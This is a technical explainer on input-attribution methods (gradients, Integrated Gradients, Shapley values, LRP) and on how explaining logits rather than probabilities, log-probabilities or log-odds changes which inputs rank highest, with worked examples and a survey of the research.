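# How the choice of output quantity changes which inputs an attribution identifies

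## What an input attribution explains

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts are tokens (words and word fragments) in a language model and usually pixels in an image classifier. Engineers and researchers use the scores for debugging and auditing. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the examples of an engineer who needs to know whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document, and a safety researcher who needs to know which part of a prompt triggered a harmful answer.

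A label or a sentence can't be divided arithmetically among inputs, so every attribution method works on a single number computed from the output. That number, written f(x) for an input x, is the explained quantity. It could be the model's raw score for an output, the output's probability, or its margin over a particular alternative. The person running the method has to choose the quantity first, and the choice often changes which inputs rank highest. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) brought 26 explanation methods into one framework in *Explaining by Removing* and noted that only a few earlier works had considered this choice explicitly.

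### From input to probability

Neural networks do arithmetic on lists of numbers. An image is already in that form, but for text, the model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Successive layers transform these numbers, and the last layer produces a raw score, the logit z, for every possible output. A classifier that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object produces 1,000 logits. A language model predicts the next token, so it produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language model does this last step. It condenses the text so far into one vector, the hidden state, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden state and a stored vector for that token.

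A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here t is the output of interest, and the sum runs over every possible output j. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model has three possible outputs with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

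Every probability therefore depends on every logit, and pₜ can rise because zₜ rose or because the other logits fell. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) points out that the probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all three logits in the example multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

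### Six ways to break down a number

The common methods accept any f, although some need f to have a gradient. In the formulas below, the input x has parts x₁ to xₙ, and φᵢ is the score of part i.

The simplest method measures how steeply f changes when part i changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, reasoning that a large slope marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. A token's embedding is a vector, so its gradient is a vector too, and the length of that vector serves as the score. This is the gradient norm:

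φᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

A length is never negative, so the gradient norm cannot separate tokens that pushed f up from tokens that pushed it down. Gradient × input keeps the sign by taking the dot product of the embedding and its gradient:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both scores use the slope at the actual input and nowhere else, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example with one input: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both methods give x a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the function by 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real one:

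φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros, represents the absence of information, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives x its full score of 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

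Erasure, or occlusion, needs no gradients. It removes one part, runs the model again and records the change:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

"Removing" usually means replacing the part with something neutral, such as a grey square over a patch of an image. Erasure misses parts that can substitute for each other. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero.

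Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this case by adding part i to every possible subset S of the other parts and averaging the effects:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the explained quantity when only the parts in S are present, and |S| is the number of parts in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) interprets the weight in the first bracket as the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the parts arrive in random order. If two words are interchangeable, whichever arrives first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. The number of subsets doubles with every added part, so beyond about 20 parts programs have to sample subsets instead of trying them all.

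Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to f(x). Each unit k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

share of unit i = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

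In this rule, aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. An input part's score is the sum of the shares that reach it. Bach and colleagues stress that conserving relevance from layer to layer does not determine a unique set of scores, so LRP is a family of rules. The versions for language models add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, and they need extra rules for attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. According to *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), one standard version of LRP is identical to gradient × input on networks with ReLU units and no constant terms.

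### Completeness

Some of these methods come with a bookkeeping guarantee called completeness:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores add up to the value of f at the input minus its value at the baseline. This holds exactly for Integrated Gradients when f is smooth enough. It also holds for Shapley values, where the baseline is the input with every part removed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the Shapley-based method SHAP, calls this property "local accuracy". LRP scores add up to f(x) itself, apart from whatever the network's constant terms absorb (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*). Scores from the gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure are not guaranteed in general to add up to either total.

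Completeness fixes only the total of the attribution scores, and only for the chosen f. It does not guarantee that the scores explain the output. In the language model GPT-2, for example, raw logits for the next token are around −100, according to Chen and colleagues, so LRP scores for such a logit must add up to about −100. Most of that total is an offset that has no effect on the model's predictions.

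In the three-output example, suppose two words produced the logits 2, 1 and 0. Word A added 1 to the first and second outputs, word B added 1 to the first output only, and without either word all three logits are 0. The Shapley values for the first output depend on the choice of f. If f is the logit, the total is 2 and each word gets 1. If f is the log-probability, the total is 0.69, of which word A gets 0.19 and word B gets 0.50. If f is the first logit minus the second, the total is 1 and word B gets all of it. All three attributions are complete, but they differ on how much word A matters relative to word B.

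### The candidates

The founding papers did not agree on which output to explain. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores. When generating images to typify a class, they explained that an image can raise the class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, which suggests a probability, though their method works for any real-valued function. Bach and colleagues assume a score where zero means maximal uncertainty, which they would get from a probability by subtracting 0.5. Covert and colleagues conclude that methods that remove inputs can explain virtually any function.

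In the main candidate output quantities below, t is the output under study and k is a foil, the alternative in the question "why this output rather than that one?"

| Explained quantity | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | zₜ | Which inputs raised the raw score of t, whatever they did to other outputs? |
| Probability | pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | Which inputs added to the share of probability that t received? |
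| Log-probability | log pₜ = zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | By what factor did each input multiply the probability of t? |
| Log-odds | log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = zₜ − log Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over every j except t | Which inputs favoured t over all other outputs together? |
| Logit difference | zₜ − zₖ = log(pₜ / pₖ) | Which inputs favoured t over the foil k? |
| Score of a whole answer | Σₛ log P(yₛ given x and y₁ … yₛ₋₁) | Which parts of the prompt x made this exact answer y more likely? |
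| Behaviour score | b(r), where r is the response to x | Which inputs made the response show more of a behaviour, such as refusal? |

Several of these quantities are closely related. The cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error in training, is −log pₜ when t is the correct output, so explaining it is the same as explaining the log-probability with the signs reversed. The log-odds formula comes from dividing pₜ by 1 − pₜ, which cancels their shared denominator. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a work on tracing outputs to training data, derives the formula in the form of a loss. When there are only two possible outputs, the log-odds and the logit difference are equal.

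Probability, log-probability and log-odds also rise and fall together, so they always rank the possible outputs in the same order. But Nguyen's measurements on a language model show that probability and log-probability can rank input tokens differently. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that gradients taken before and after the softmax can also lead to very different conclusions.

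The last two rows of the table concern whole responses. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, so each token has a probability given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the answer. The logarithm of this product is the sum in the table, which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses as its attribution target. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the response's probability with the token by its probability without the token, then taking the logarithm. This is erasure with the whole-answer score as f. The behaviour score b comes from a classifier, a rule or a second model that judges the response, so differently worded refusals can receive the same value.

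Attributions can explain many output quantities, with no fixed list. Liu and colleagues use the gradient norm to explain a single logit, the model's confidence, and the entire distribution over next tokens. Because the distribution is not a single number, they find the direction in which a small shift of the hidden state changes the distribution most, then explain the hidden state's component along that direction.

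### Method, baseline and eligible inputs

The quantity to explain is one of several choices behind an attribution, and the method does not determine it, though in practice it can seem to. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) applied the gradient norm, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients to the raw logit of the next word, but applied erasure to its softmax probability, even though erasure works just as well on a logit. When the method and the quantity both change like this, a difference between the erasure scores and the gradient scores could come from either or both.

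The choice of baseline also affects an attribution, independently of the output quantity. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), using two different baselines. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second input changes along the path, so it gets the full attribution of 1. Both results are correct for their respective baselines.

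An attribution also depends on which inputs may receive a score. In Nguyen's example, a model is translating "The dog is black" into French and has so far written "Le chien est". When it predicts "noir", its input includes its own French words as well as the prompt. If every token can receive a score, much of the credit goes to the French words, which do help to predict the next one. If the French words stay in the input but cannot receive a score, "black" scores highest.

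Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods were set up comparably before concluding that they disagree, starting with whether both explain the same number and divide the input into the same parts. A comparison of explained quantities should keep the model, method, baseline and eligible inputs the same and change only the explained quantity, f.

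## Raw logits compared with normalised scores

A probability, unlike a logit, measures an output relative to all the others. An input that raises every logit by the same amount does not change the model's prediction, but it gets a high attribution when the explained quantity is a logit. Its attribution is zero when the explained quantity is a normalised score (a probability or log-probability), because the derivative of the softmax is zero when all logits change equally.

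### The derivative of the softmax

Let t be the output to explain. Its log-probability is

log pₜ = zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When a single logit zᵢ changes slightly, the first term changes only if i is t. The symbol δᵢₜ expresses this: it equals 1 when i = t and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ. Together:

∂ log pₜ / ∂zᵢ = δᵢₜ − pᵢ

Multiplying by pₜ turns this into the derivative of the probability itself:

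∂pₜ / ∂zᵢ = pₜ (δᵢₜ − pᵢ)

If three outputs have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the first probability changes at a rate of 0.22 with its own logit, −0.16 with the second and −0.06 with the third. These rates add up to zero, so raising all three logits by the same amount does not change the probability.

The chain rule extends the result to an input x. It multiplies each derivative by the effect of x on that logit and adds up the products:

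∂ log pₜ / ∂x = ∂zₜ/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x

The gradient of pₜ is the same expression times pₜ. *ECSEL* (2026), which proposes a classifier built from learned equations, derives the same formula for proportional changes in an input.

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the output's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Suppose x is shared evidence, meaning that it raises a group of logits, including zₜ, at the same rate s and has no effect on the rest. The gradient of zₜ is then s, and the average gradient is s times the group's total probability, so the gradient of the log-probability is s times the total probability of the outputs outside the group. Evidence shared by all outputs therefore cancels completely, and evidence shared by only the likely outputs cancels almost completely.

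### Three inputs and three outputs

A small model shows how this can change the ranking. It has three inputs, all equal to 1, and three outputs:

z_A = 3x₁ + 2x₂
z_B = 3x₁
z_C = −2x₃

If A and B are two breeds of dog and C is a teapot, x₁ could be fur, x₂ a marking that only breed A has, and x₃ a patch of grass that is evidence against a teapot. The logits for A, B and C are 5, 3 and −2. Their exponentials are 148.41, 20.09 and 0.14, which add up to 168.63, so the probabilities are about 0.880, 0.119 and 0.0008.

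The gradient of z_A is (3, 2, 0), with fur on top. For log p_A, each input needs the weighted average subtracted:

- x₁: 3 − (0.880 × 3 + 0.119 × 3) = 3 × 0.0008 = 0.0024
- x₂: 2 − 0.880 × 2 = 0.240
- x₃: 0 − 0.0008 × (−2) = 0.0016

x₂ now has the largest attribution, by a factor of 100. Fur made both breeds more likely, so it favoured A only over the teapot, which was never likely.

The result does not depend on using gradients. Setting one input to zero at a time and recording the change gives the same order:

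| Explained quantity and method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_A, gradient or erasure | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| log p_A, gradient | 0.0024 | 0.240 | 0.0016 |
| log p_A, erasure | 0.015 | 0.569 | 0.005 |
| p_A, gradient | 0.0021 | 0.211 | 0.0014 |

The documentation of at least one popular tool contradicts this. Inseq, a software library for attributing the outputs of text-generating models, explains the probability of the next token by default. Its tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* calls this fairly standard practice, arguing that most studies attribute logits and that the softmax step from logits to probabilities "doesn't affect the attribution scores". In the example above, that step changes the scores from (3, 2, 0) to (0.0021, 0.211, 0.0014).

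The softmax preserves the order of the outputs, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. It preserves the ranking of inputs by attribution score only in special cases, such as when the inputs affect zₜ and no other logit. The gradient of pₜ is then pₜ(1 − pₜ) times the gradient of zₜ, so every score shrinks by the same factor. But language models compute all their logits from the same hidden state, so an input word that affects one logit usually affects thousands. Inseq's default setting attributes a quantity other than the logit, so its scores are not directly comparable with published logit attributions.

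### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this cancellation into a general argument against logit attributions. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit:

z̃ᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) + g(x)

The shift cancels in the softmax, just as an added constant does. The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input and has the same training loss. But the gradient of each logit has changed by the gradient of g, and g could be any differentiable function of the input.

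In the three-input model, adding 10x₃ to all the logits changes the logit attribution of A from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 10), so the grass gets the highest attribution. Adding −3x₁ instead changes it to (0, 2, 0), so the fur gets none. The gradient of log p_A is the same in all three versions. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

Other attribution methods have the same problem. Erasure on a shifted logit includes the change in g when an input is removed, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add the attributions of g to the original ones. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because each set of scores adds up to the change in its own version of the logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* argues that Integrated Gradients should explain only post-softmax scores,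 since with logits its results depend on how a network happens to produce its outputs.

### Networks altered to mislead

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added such a shift to VGG19, a standard classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all 1,000 logits, which left the probabilities unchanged.

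Lerma and Lucas then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a convolutional layer by the gradient of the explained quantity. When they explained the logit, the altered network's heatmaps for a soccer ball and a dog highlighted the top left corner instead of the object. The heatmap for the class "maze" in the soccer picture also highlighted that corner. When they explained the probability, the altered network's heatmaps matched those of the original. They show only a few pictures, but the result for probabilities follows algebraically for every image.

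Further training would not repair the altered network, because the added term does not affect the loss and so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero. Lerma and Lucas point out that somebody could upload such a model to a public repository, and users would struggle to notice because its outputs are the same as the original's. They also suggest that a similar shift could arise by accident.

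Some heatmaps can change by more than a single added number without changing the prediction. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, produces maps whose values add up to the class's logit, provided that the classifier ends in a linear layer without constant terms. Setpal and Liu (2026) proved in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that adding any grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the implied prediction unchanged, as long as the grid is the same for each class. A set of maps can therefore highlight any region and still match the prediction. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the added grid.

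An attacker can also use training to distort the maps. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) fine-tuned four ImageNet classifiers for one epoch so that their heatmaps would highlight the edges of the image. They then measured the mean squared difference between the maps before and after fine-tuning, with map values between 0 and 1. On three of the classifiers, the difference was between 0.10 and 0.25 for Grad-CAM maps of the logit, but only 0.04 to 0.06 when they first subtracted the average of the rival logits from the logit. This suggests that much of the deception worked through changes common to all the logits. On the fourth classifier, ConvNeXt, the subtraction made no real difference (0.111 without it and 0.115 with it).

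### Do ordinary networks contain such shifts?

All of this shows that logit attributions can be arbitrary, but not that they are in networks nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret raised this problem themselves, since logit gradients in ordinary image classifiers tend to highlight the object.

They hypothesise that a classifier's logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. exp(zᵢ(x)) would then be proportional to how likely the image x is among images of class i, and the gradient of the logit would point towards more typical images of the class. They trained versions of an image classifier whose implicit models matched real images better or worse than usual, then deleted the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least relevant. The better-matched version was best at identifying pixels the classifier could do without, and the worse-matched version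 was worst. The same held when they used the gradients from every version to delete pixels for one fixed classifier. So a logit heatmap can look sensible because it reflects what a typical dog looks like, which may not be what made the model choose one breed over another.

Piland and colleagues tested this more directly on ImageNet classifiers. Using 5,000 images and four unmodified classifiers, they compared Grad-CAM maps before and after subtracting the average rival logit. Subtraction would have removed any large shift common to all logits and changed the maps, but the mean squared difference was below 0.001 for all four classifiers. On this evidence, the objection is right about uniform shifts in these networks.

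Logits and normalised scores can still give different maps. Piland and colleagues also tried subtracting the logarithm of the rivals' averaged exponentials, which gives the gradient of the log-odds. This time the difference was between 0.06 and 0.09 for three of the classifiers and 0.006 for ConvNeXt. An average over 999 rivals weights them equally, whereas the log-odds give most weight to the strongest. A dog breed probably shares a lot of evidence with a few other breeds and very little with the average ImageNet class. In the three-input model, subtracting the average of z_B and z_C from z_A gives (1.5, 2, 1). Fur keeps a large score because the teapot counts as much as the other breed.

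Piland and colleagues count a close match with ordinary Grad-CAM in favour of subtracting the average. This is reasonable if the aim is a drop-in replacement, but a close match is not evidence that the original maps were right.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, studied how training the final layer affects attribution maps. They froze pretrained image networks and trained only a new final layer. As an illustration, they constructed two final layers that make identical predictions and differ only by a single vector added to every class's weights. They placed images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive LRP attribution for "bighorn" fell on the bighorn image. The share was 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

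Gairola and colleagues then compared final layers trained with two different losses. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, does not change when all logits shift equally. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it penalises a shift that raises the wrong classes. With binary cross-entropy, the share of LRP attribution on the correct image rose from 52% to 92% for a network pretrained with DINO, and from 19% to 51% for one pretrained with CLIP. Gairola and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled shifts explain the difference, which is plausible. But the two losses also train the final layer to compute different functions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing shifts. On conventional networks, gradient × input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently.

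Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, tried a similar remedy. They kept a classifier's original output layer for its predictions and trained a second one on yes-or-no questions to produce the heatmaps. On ImageNet, the share of images where the model named the object correctly and Grad-CAM located it rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for the VGG-16 network, but fell slightly for ResNet-50 (from 41.1% to 40.3%) and InceptionV3 (from 34.6% to 33.7%). A drawback is that the heatmaps describe the second output layer, while the first one still makes the decision.

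### Shifts in language models

The evidence for shifts is stronger in language models. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden state h and a token's stored vector, so the average logit over the vocabulary is μ · h, where μ is the average of the stored vectors. If μ is not zero, all the logits share a component that depends on the input.

In trained language models, μ is typically not zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces this largely to Adam, the standard optimiser for these models. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token. These values sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the updates to the stored vectors cancel and μ does not move. Adam rescales the updates for each vector separately, so they no longer cancel and the vectors drift away from the origin together.

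Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, remove the drift by subtracting μ from every stored vector after each training step. They do this to stop logits from growing so large that training becomes unstable. The subtraction makes the average logit zero and leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

Engineers can also shift a finished model's logits for reasons unrelated to attribution. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) compressed the output layers of language models by storing each weight in as few as 2 or 4 bits. They first subtracted a multiple of μ from every stored vector, choosing the multiple that best preserved the model's predictions after compression. In the seven models they tested, including Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5 and BLOOM, the shifted versions reproduced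 the original probabilities up to rounding error before compression. For Phi-4-mini at 4 bits, the best multiple was 4. That shift subtracts 4μ · h from every logit, so it can change a logit attribution while leaving the predictions and the log-probability attributions unchanged.

Gemma 4 was an exception. It passes each logit through a function that limits its size before the softmax, so a shift applied before this function changes the probabilities. Kadav and colleagues had to add the shift back before the function to keep the predictions the same. In such models, fewer changes to the stored vectors leave the predictions unchanged, although a shift applied after the function would still cancel in the softmax.

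These papers show that language models can have an input-dependent shift, but they do not cover attribution or measure how much the shift affects the ranking of a prompt's words. An engineer can check this for a given prompt by attributing μ · h separately and comparing the scores with those for the target logit. If the scores for μ · h are small by comparison, the uniform shift is not distorting the result, though evidence shared with close rivals still could be.

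### The case for logits

Logits have practical advantages, most clearly when the model is confident. The derivative of the probability pₜ with respect to its own logit is pₜ(1 − pₜ), which saturates as pₜ approaches 1, falling to about 0.0001 when pₜ is 0.9999. The log-probability also saturates, because its derivative is 1 − pₜ. A logit's gradient does not shrink in this way.

In exact arithmetic, shrinking all the scores for one prediction by the same factor would not change their order, but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that random noise from training can easily dominate gradients that are close to zero. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores* therefore accepts logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient at a single point. It prefers normalised scores for Integrated Gradients, which also collects gradients from inputs where the model is less certain.

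Normalised gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss, which barely changes the loss but can change its gradient enormously. Unlike a shift of the logits, this slightly alters the model's outputs. It has little effect on erasure, which compares values of the loss rather than its slope.

Logits are also easier to split into contributions from the network's internal parts, because the final step from hidden state to logit is linear. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes predictions to layers, notes that methods that split logits this way cannot give each part's contribution to the probability, so it runs Integrated Gradients through the softmax instead. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits to internal components, and acknowledges that it misses some mechanisms that suppress an output because it stops before the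 softmax.

The most important argument for logits is that they leave out evidence against rival outputs. In the three-input model, x₃ helps A only by lowering the logit of C, yet it gets a positive score for log p_A. The score is tiny because C is so unlikely. If z_C were 8 − 4x₃ instead, C would have a probability of 0.24 and the gradient of log p_A would be (0.73, 0.67, 0.98). The grass (x₃) would then rank first for breed A, even though it has no effect on z_A. The logit's gradient, (3, 2, 0), is a better guide to which parts of the picture look like breed A.

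When a picture contains two objects, the choice between logits and probabilities can affect whether a heatmap separates them. *Score-CAM* (2019), which weights activations by the score they produce, gives an example with a dog and a cat. The heatmap for "cat" covered both animals when the weights came from logits, but separated them when the weights came from probabilities.

The argument for leaving out rival outputs comes from Simonyan and colleagues, who made it for generating images rather than for making heatmaps of existing ones. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images "not visually prominent". For heatmaps, they used the unnormalised score again without giving a separate reason.

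A program that generates an image can change any pixel, so it could suppress every other class without drawing anything that resembles a dog. In attribution, however, the image is fixed. If part of it suppressed a strong competing class, that part helped produce the prediction, and an explanation of why the model predicted "dog" should include it.

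## Probability, log-probability and log-odds of the same output

The softmax cancels the evidence that all outputs share, but the normalised score can still be the probability, the log-probability or the log-odds. All three rank a model's possible outputs in the same order, but methods that average over many points, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can rank the inputs differently depending on the score. Methods that use the gradient at a single point or remove one input part at a time give the same input ranking for all three.

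### When the rankings agree

The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, and the derivative of log(p / (1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)). The chain rule then links the gradients with respect to the input:

∇p = p · ∇log p

∇log-odds = ∇log p / (1 − p)

For a given input, the probability p is fixed, so switching between probability, log-probability and log-odds multiplies the gradient for every input part by the same positive factor. If p is 0.9, the gradient of the probability is 0.9 times the gradient of the log-probability, and the gradient of the log-odds is 10 times the gradient of the log-probability. Gradient norm and gradient × input scores are multiplied by the same factors, which changes their size but not their signs or order.

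Erasure keeps the order for a different reason. Every part's score starts from the same f(x), so the highest score goes to the part whose removal leaves f lowest. Log-probability and log-odds both rise with probability, so all three rank the parts in the same order. For example, the log ratios in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* rank prompt tokens in the same order as differences in probability would.

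This holds only for signed scores. People who want the most influential words in either direction often sort by absolute value, and then the choice of output quantity matters even for erasure. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.5. Deleting word A lowers it to 0.1, and deleting word B raises it to 0.95.

| Explained quantity | Size of A's effect | Size of B's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.45 |
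| Log-probability | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.94 |

B has the larger effect on the probability and the log-odds, but A has the larger effect on the log-probability. Gradient scores have the same order for all three quantities, even when ranked by absolute value, because changing the quantity multiplies every score, positive or negative, by the same factor.

The factor is the same for all inputs within a single prediction, but it varies with p across predictions. Averaging gradient scores over many predictions can therefore produce different overall rankings of the inputs for probability, log-probability and log-odds.

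### Saturation

The scores weight a change differently at different levels of confidence. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a tutorial for a software library that computes Shapley values, compares a rise in probability from 98% to 99.99% with a rise from 50% to 60%. The table below shows both on all three scales, along with a rise near zero.

| Change in probability | Rise in p | Rise in log p | Rise in log-odds |
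|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.020 | 5.30 | 5.32 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.98 to 0.9999 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 5.32 |

The middle change is the largest in probability and the smallest in log-odds. When the probability is near 0, a change in log-probability is close to the change in log-odds, and both depend on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. When the probability is near 1, a change in log-probability is close to the change in probability.

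These differences come from saturation. A small increase in the log-odds raises the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much and the log-probability by 1 − p times as much. At p = 0.5 the two factors are 0.25 and 0.5. At p = 0.99 both are about 0.01. At p = 0.01 the factor for the probability is about 0.01, but the factor for the log-probability is 0.99. The probability therefore saturates near 0 and near 1, the log-probability saturates only near 1, and the log-odds do not saturate.

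*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* derives the factor 1 − pₜ from the logits, where pₜ is the probability of output t. Because the paper concerns training data, it differentiates with respect to the model's weights, but the algebra is the same for inputs. The derivative of the log-odds of t is 1 with respect to the logit of t and −pᵢ / (1 − pₜ) with respect to the logit of each other output i. The fraction pᵢ / (1 − pₜ) is output i's share of the probability not assigned to t, so the shares add up to 1. Multiplying every derivative by 1 − pₜ gives the derivatives of the log-probability.

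Suppose three outputs have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The derivatives of the first output's log-odds with respect to the three logits are 1, −0.73 and −0.27. The derivatives of its log-probability are 0.33, −0.24 and −0.09, about a third as large. If the first output's probability rose to 0.9999 and the ratio between the other two probabilities stayed the same, the log-odds derivatives would not change, but each log-probability derivative would be a ten-thousandth of the matching log-odds derivative.

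The derivation also shows that the length of the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits lies between √(1 + 1/(V − 1)) and √2, where V is the number of possible outputs, however confident the model is. These bounds do not apply to the gradient with respect to the inputs, because the logits may stop responding to an input.

When the model is very confident, a program has to compute the log-odds directly from the logits, because p may round to exactly 1, and log(p / (1 − p)) then divides by zero.

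### Averages over a path

The probability changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the input, so the factor linking the three gradients changes too. The three scores therefore weight parts of the path differently.

Take a model with two inputs, a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1). Its log-odds are

L = −6 + 4 · min(2x₁, 1) + 3 · max(2x₂ − 1, 0)

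Only x₁ has an effect on the first half of the path, where it raises the log-odds from −6 to −2, and only x₂ has an effect on the second half, where it raises them from −2 to 1. The probability rises from 0.002 to 0.119 on the first half and then to 0.731 on the second, so about 84% of its rise comes from x₂.

| Explained quantity | Integrated Gradients for x₁ | Integrated Gradients for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
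| Log-odds | 4 | 3 |
| Log-probability | 3.88 | 1.81 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The changing factor can reorder the inputs only if their relative influence also changes along the path, as it usually does in a deep network. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so the gradient points in the same direction all along the path. The factor then scales every input's contribution equally at each step, and the three scores rank the inputs in the same order.

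### Averages over subsets

Shapley values average over subsets of the input, and the probability can differ greatly from one subset to another. Suppose three words in a prompt produce an output with these probabilities:

| Words present | Probability of the output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.9 |

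Subtracting the Shapley formula for word 2 from the formula for word 1 cancels most of the terms:

φ₁ − φ₂ = ½ [f({1}) − f({2})] + ½ [f({1,3}) − f({2,3})]

Only four of the eight probabilities affect which of the two words ranks higher. For the probability, the difference is ½(0.02 − 0.01) + ½(0.5 − 0.8) = −0.145, so word 2 ranks higher. For the log-probability it is ½ log(0.02/0.01) + ½ log(0.5/0.8) = 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11, so word 1 ranks higher. The full results are:

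| Explained quantity | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.530 | 0.895 |
| Log-probability | 1.00 | 0.89 | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Log-odds | 1.34 | 1.68 | 4.47 | 7.49 |

Without word 3, the output has a probability of 2% with word 1 and 1% with word 2. This difference is 0.01 in probability but 0.69 in log-probability, because differences in log-probability depend only on the ratio. With word 3, the output has a probability of 50% with word 1 and 80% with word 2, a difference of 0.30 in probability but only 0.47 in log-probability. Log-probability therefore gives more weight to the doubling from 1% to 2% than to the rise from 50% to 80%.

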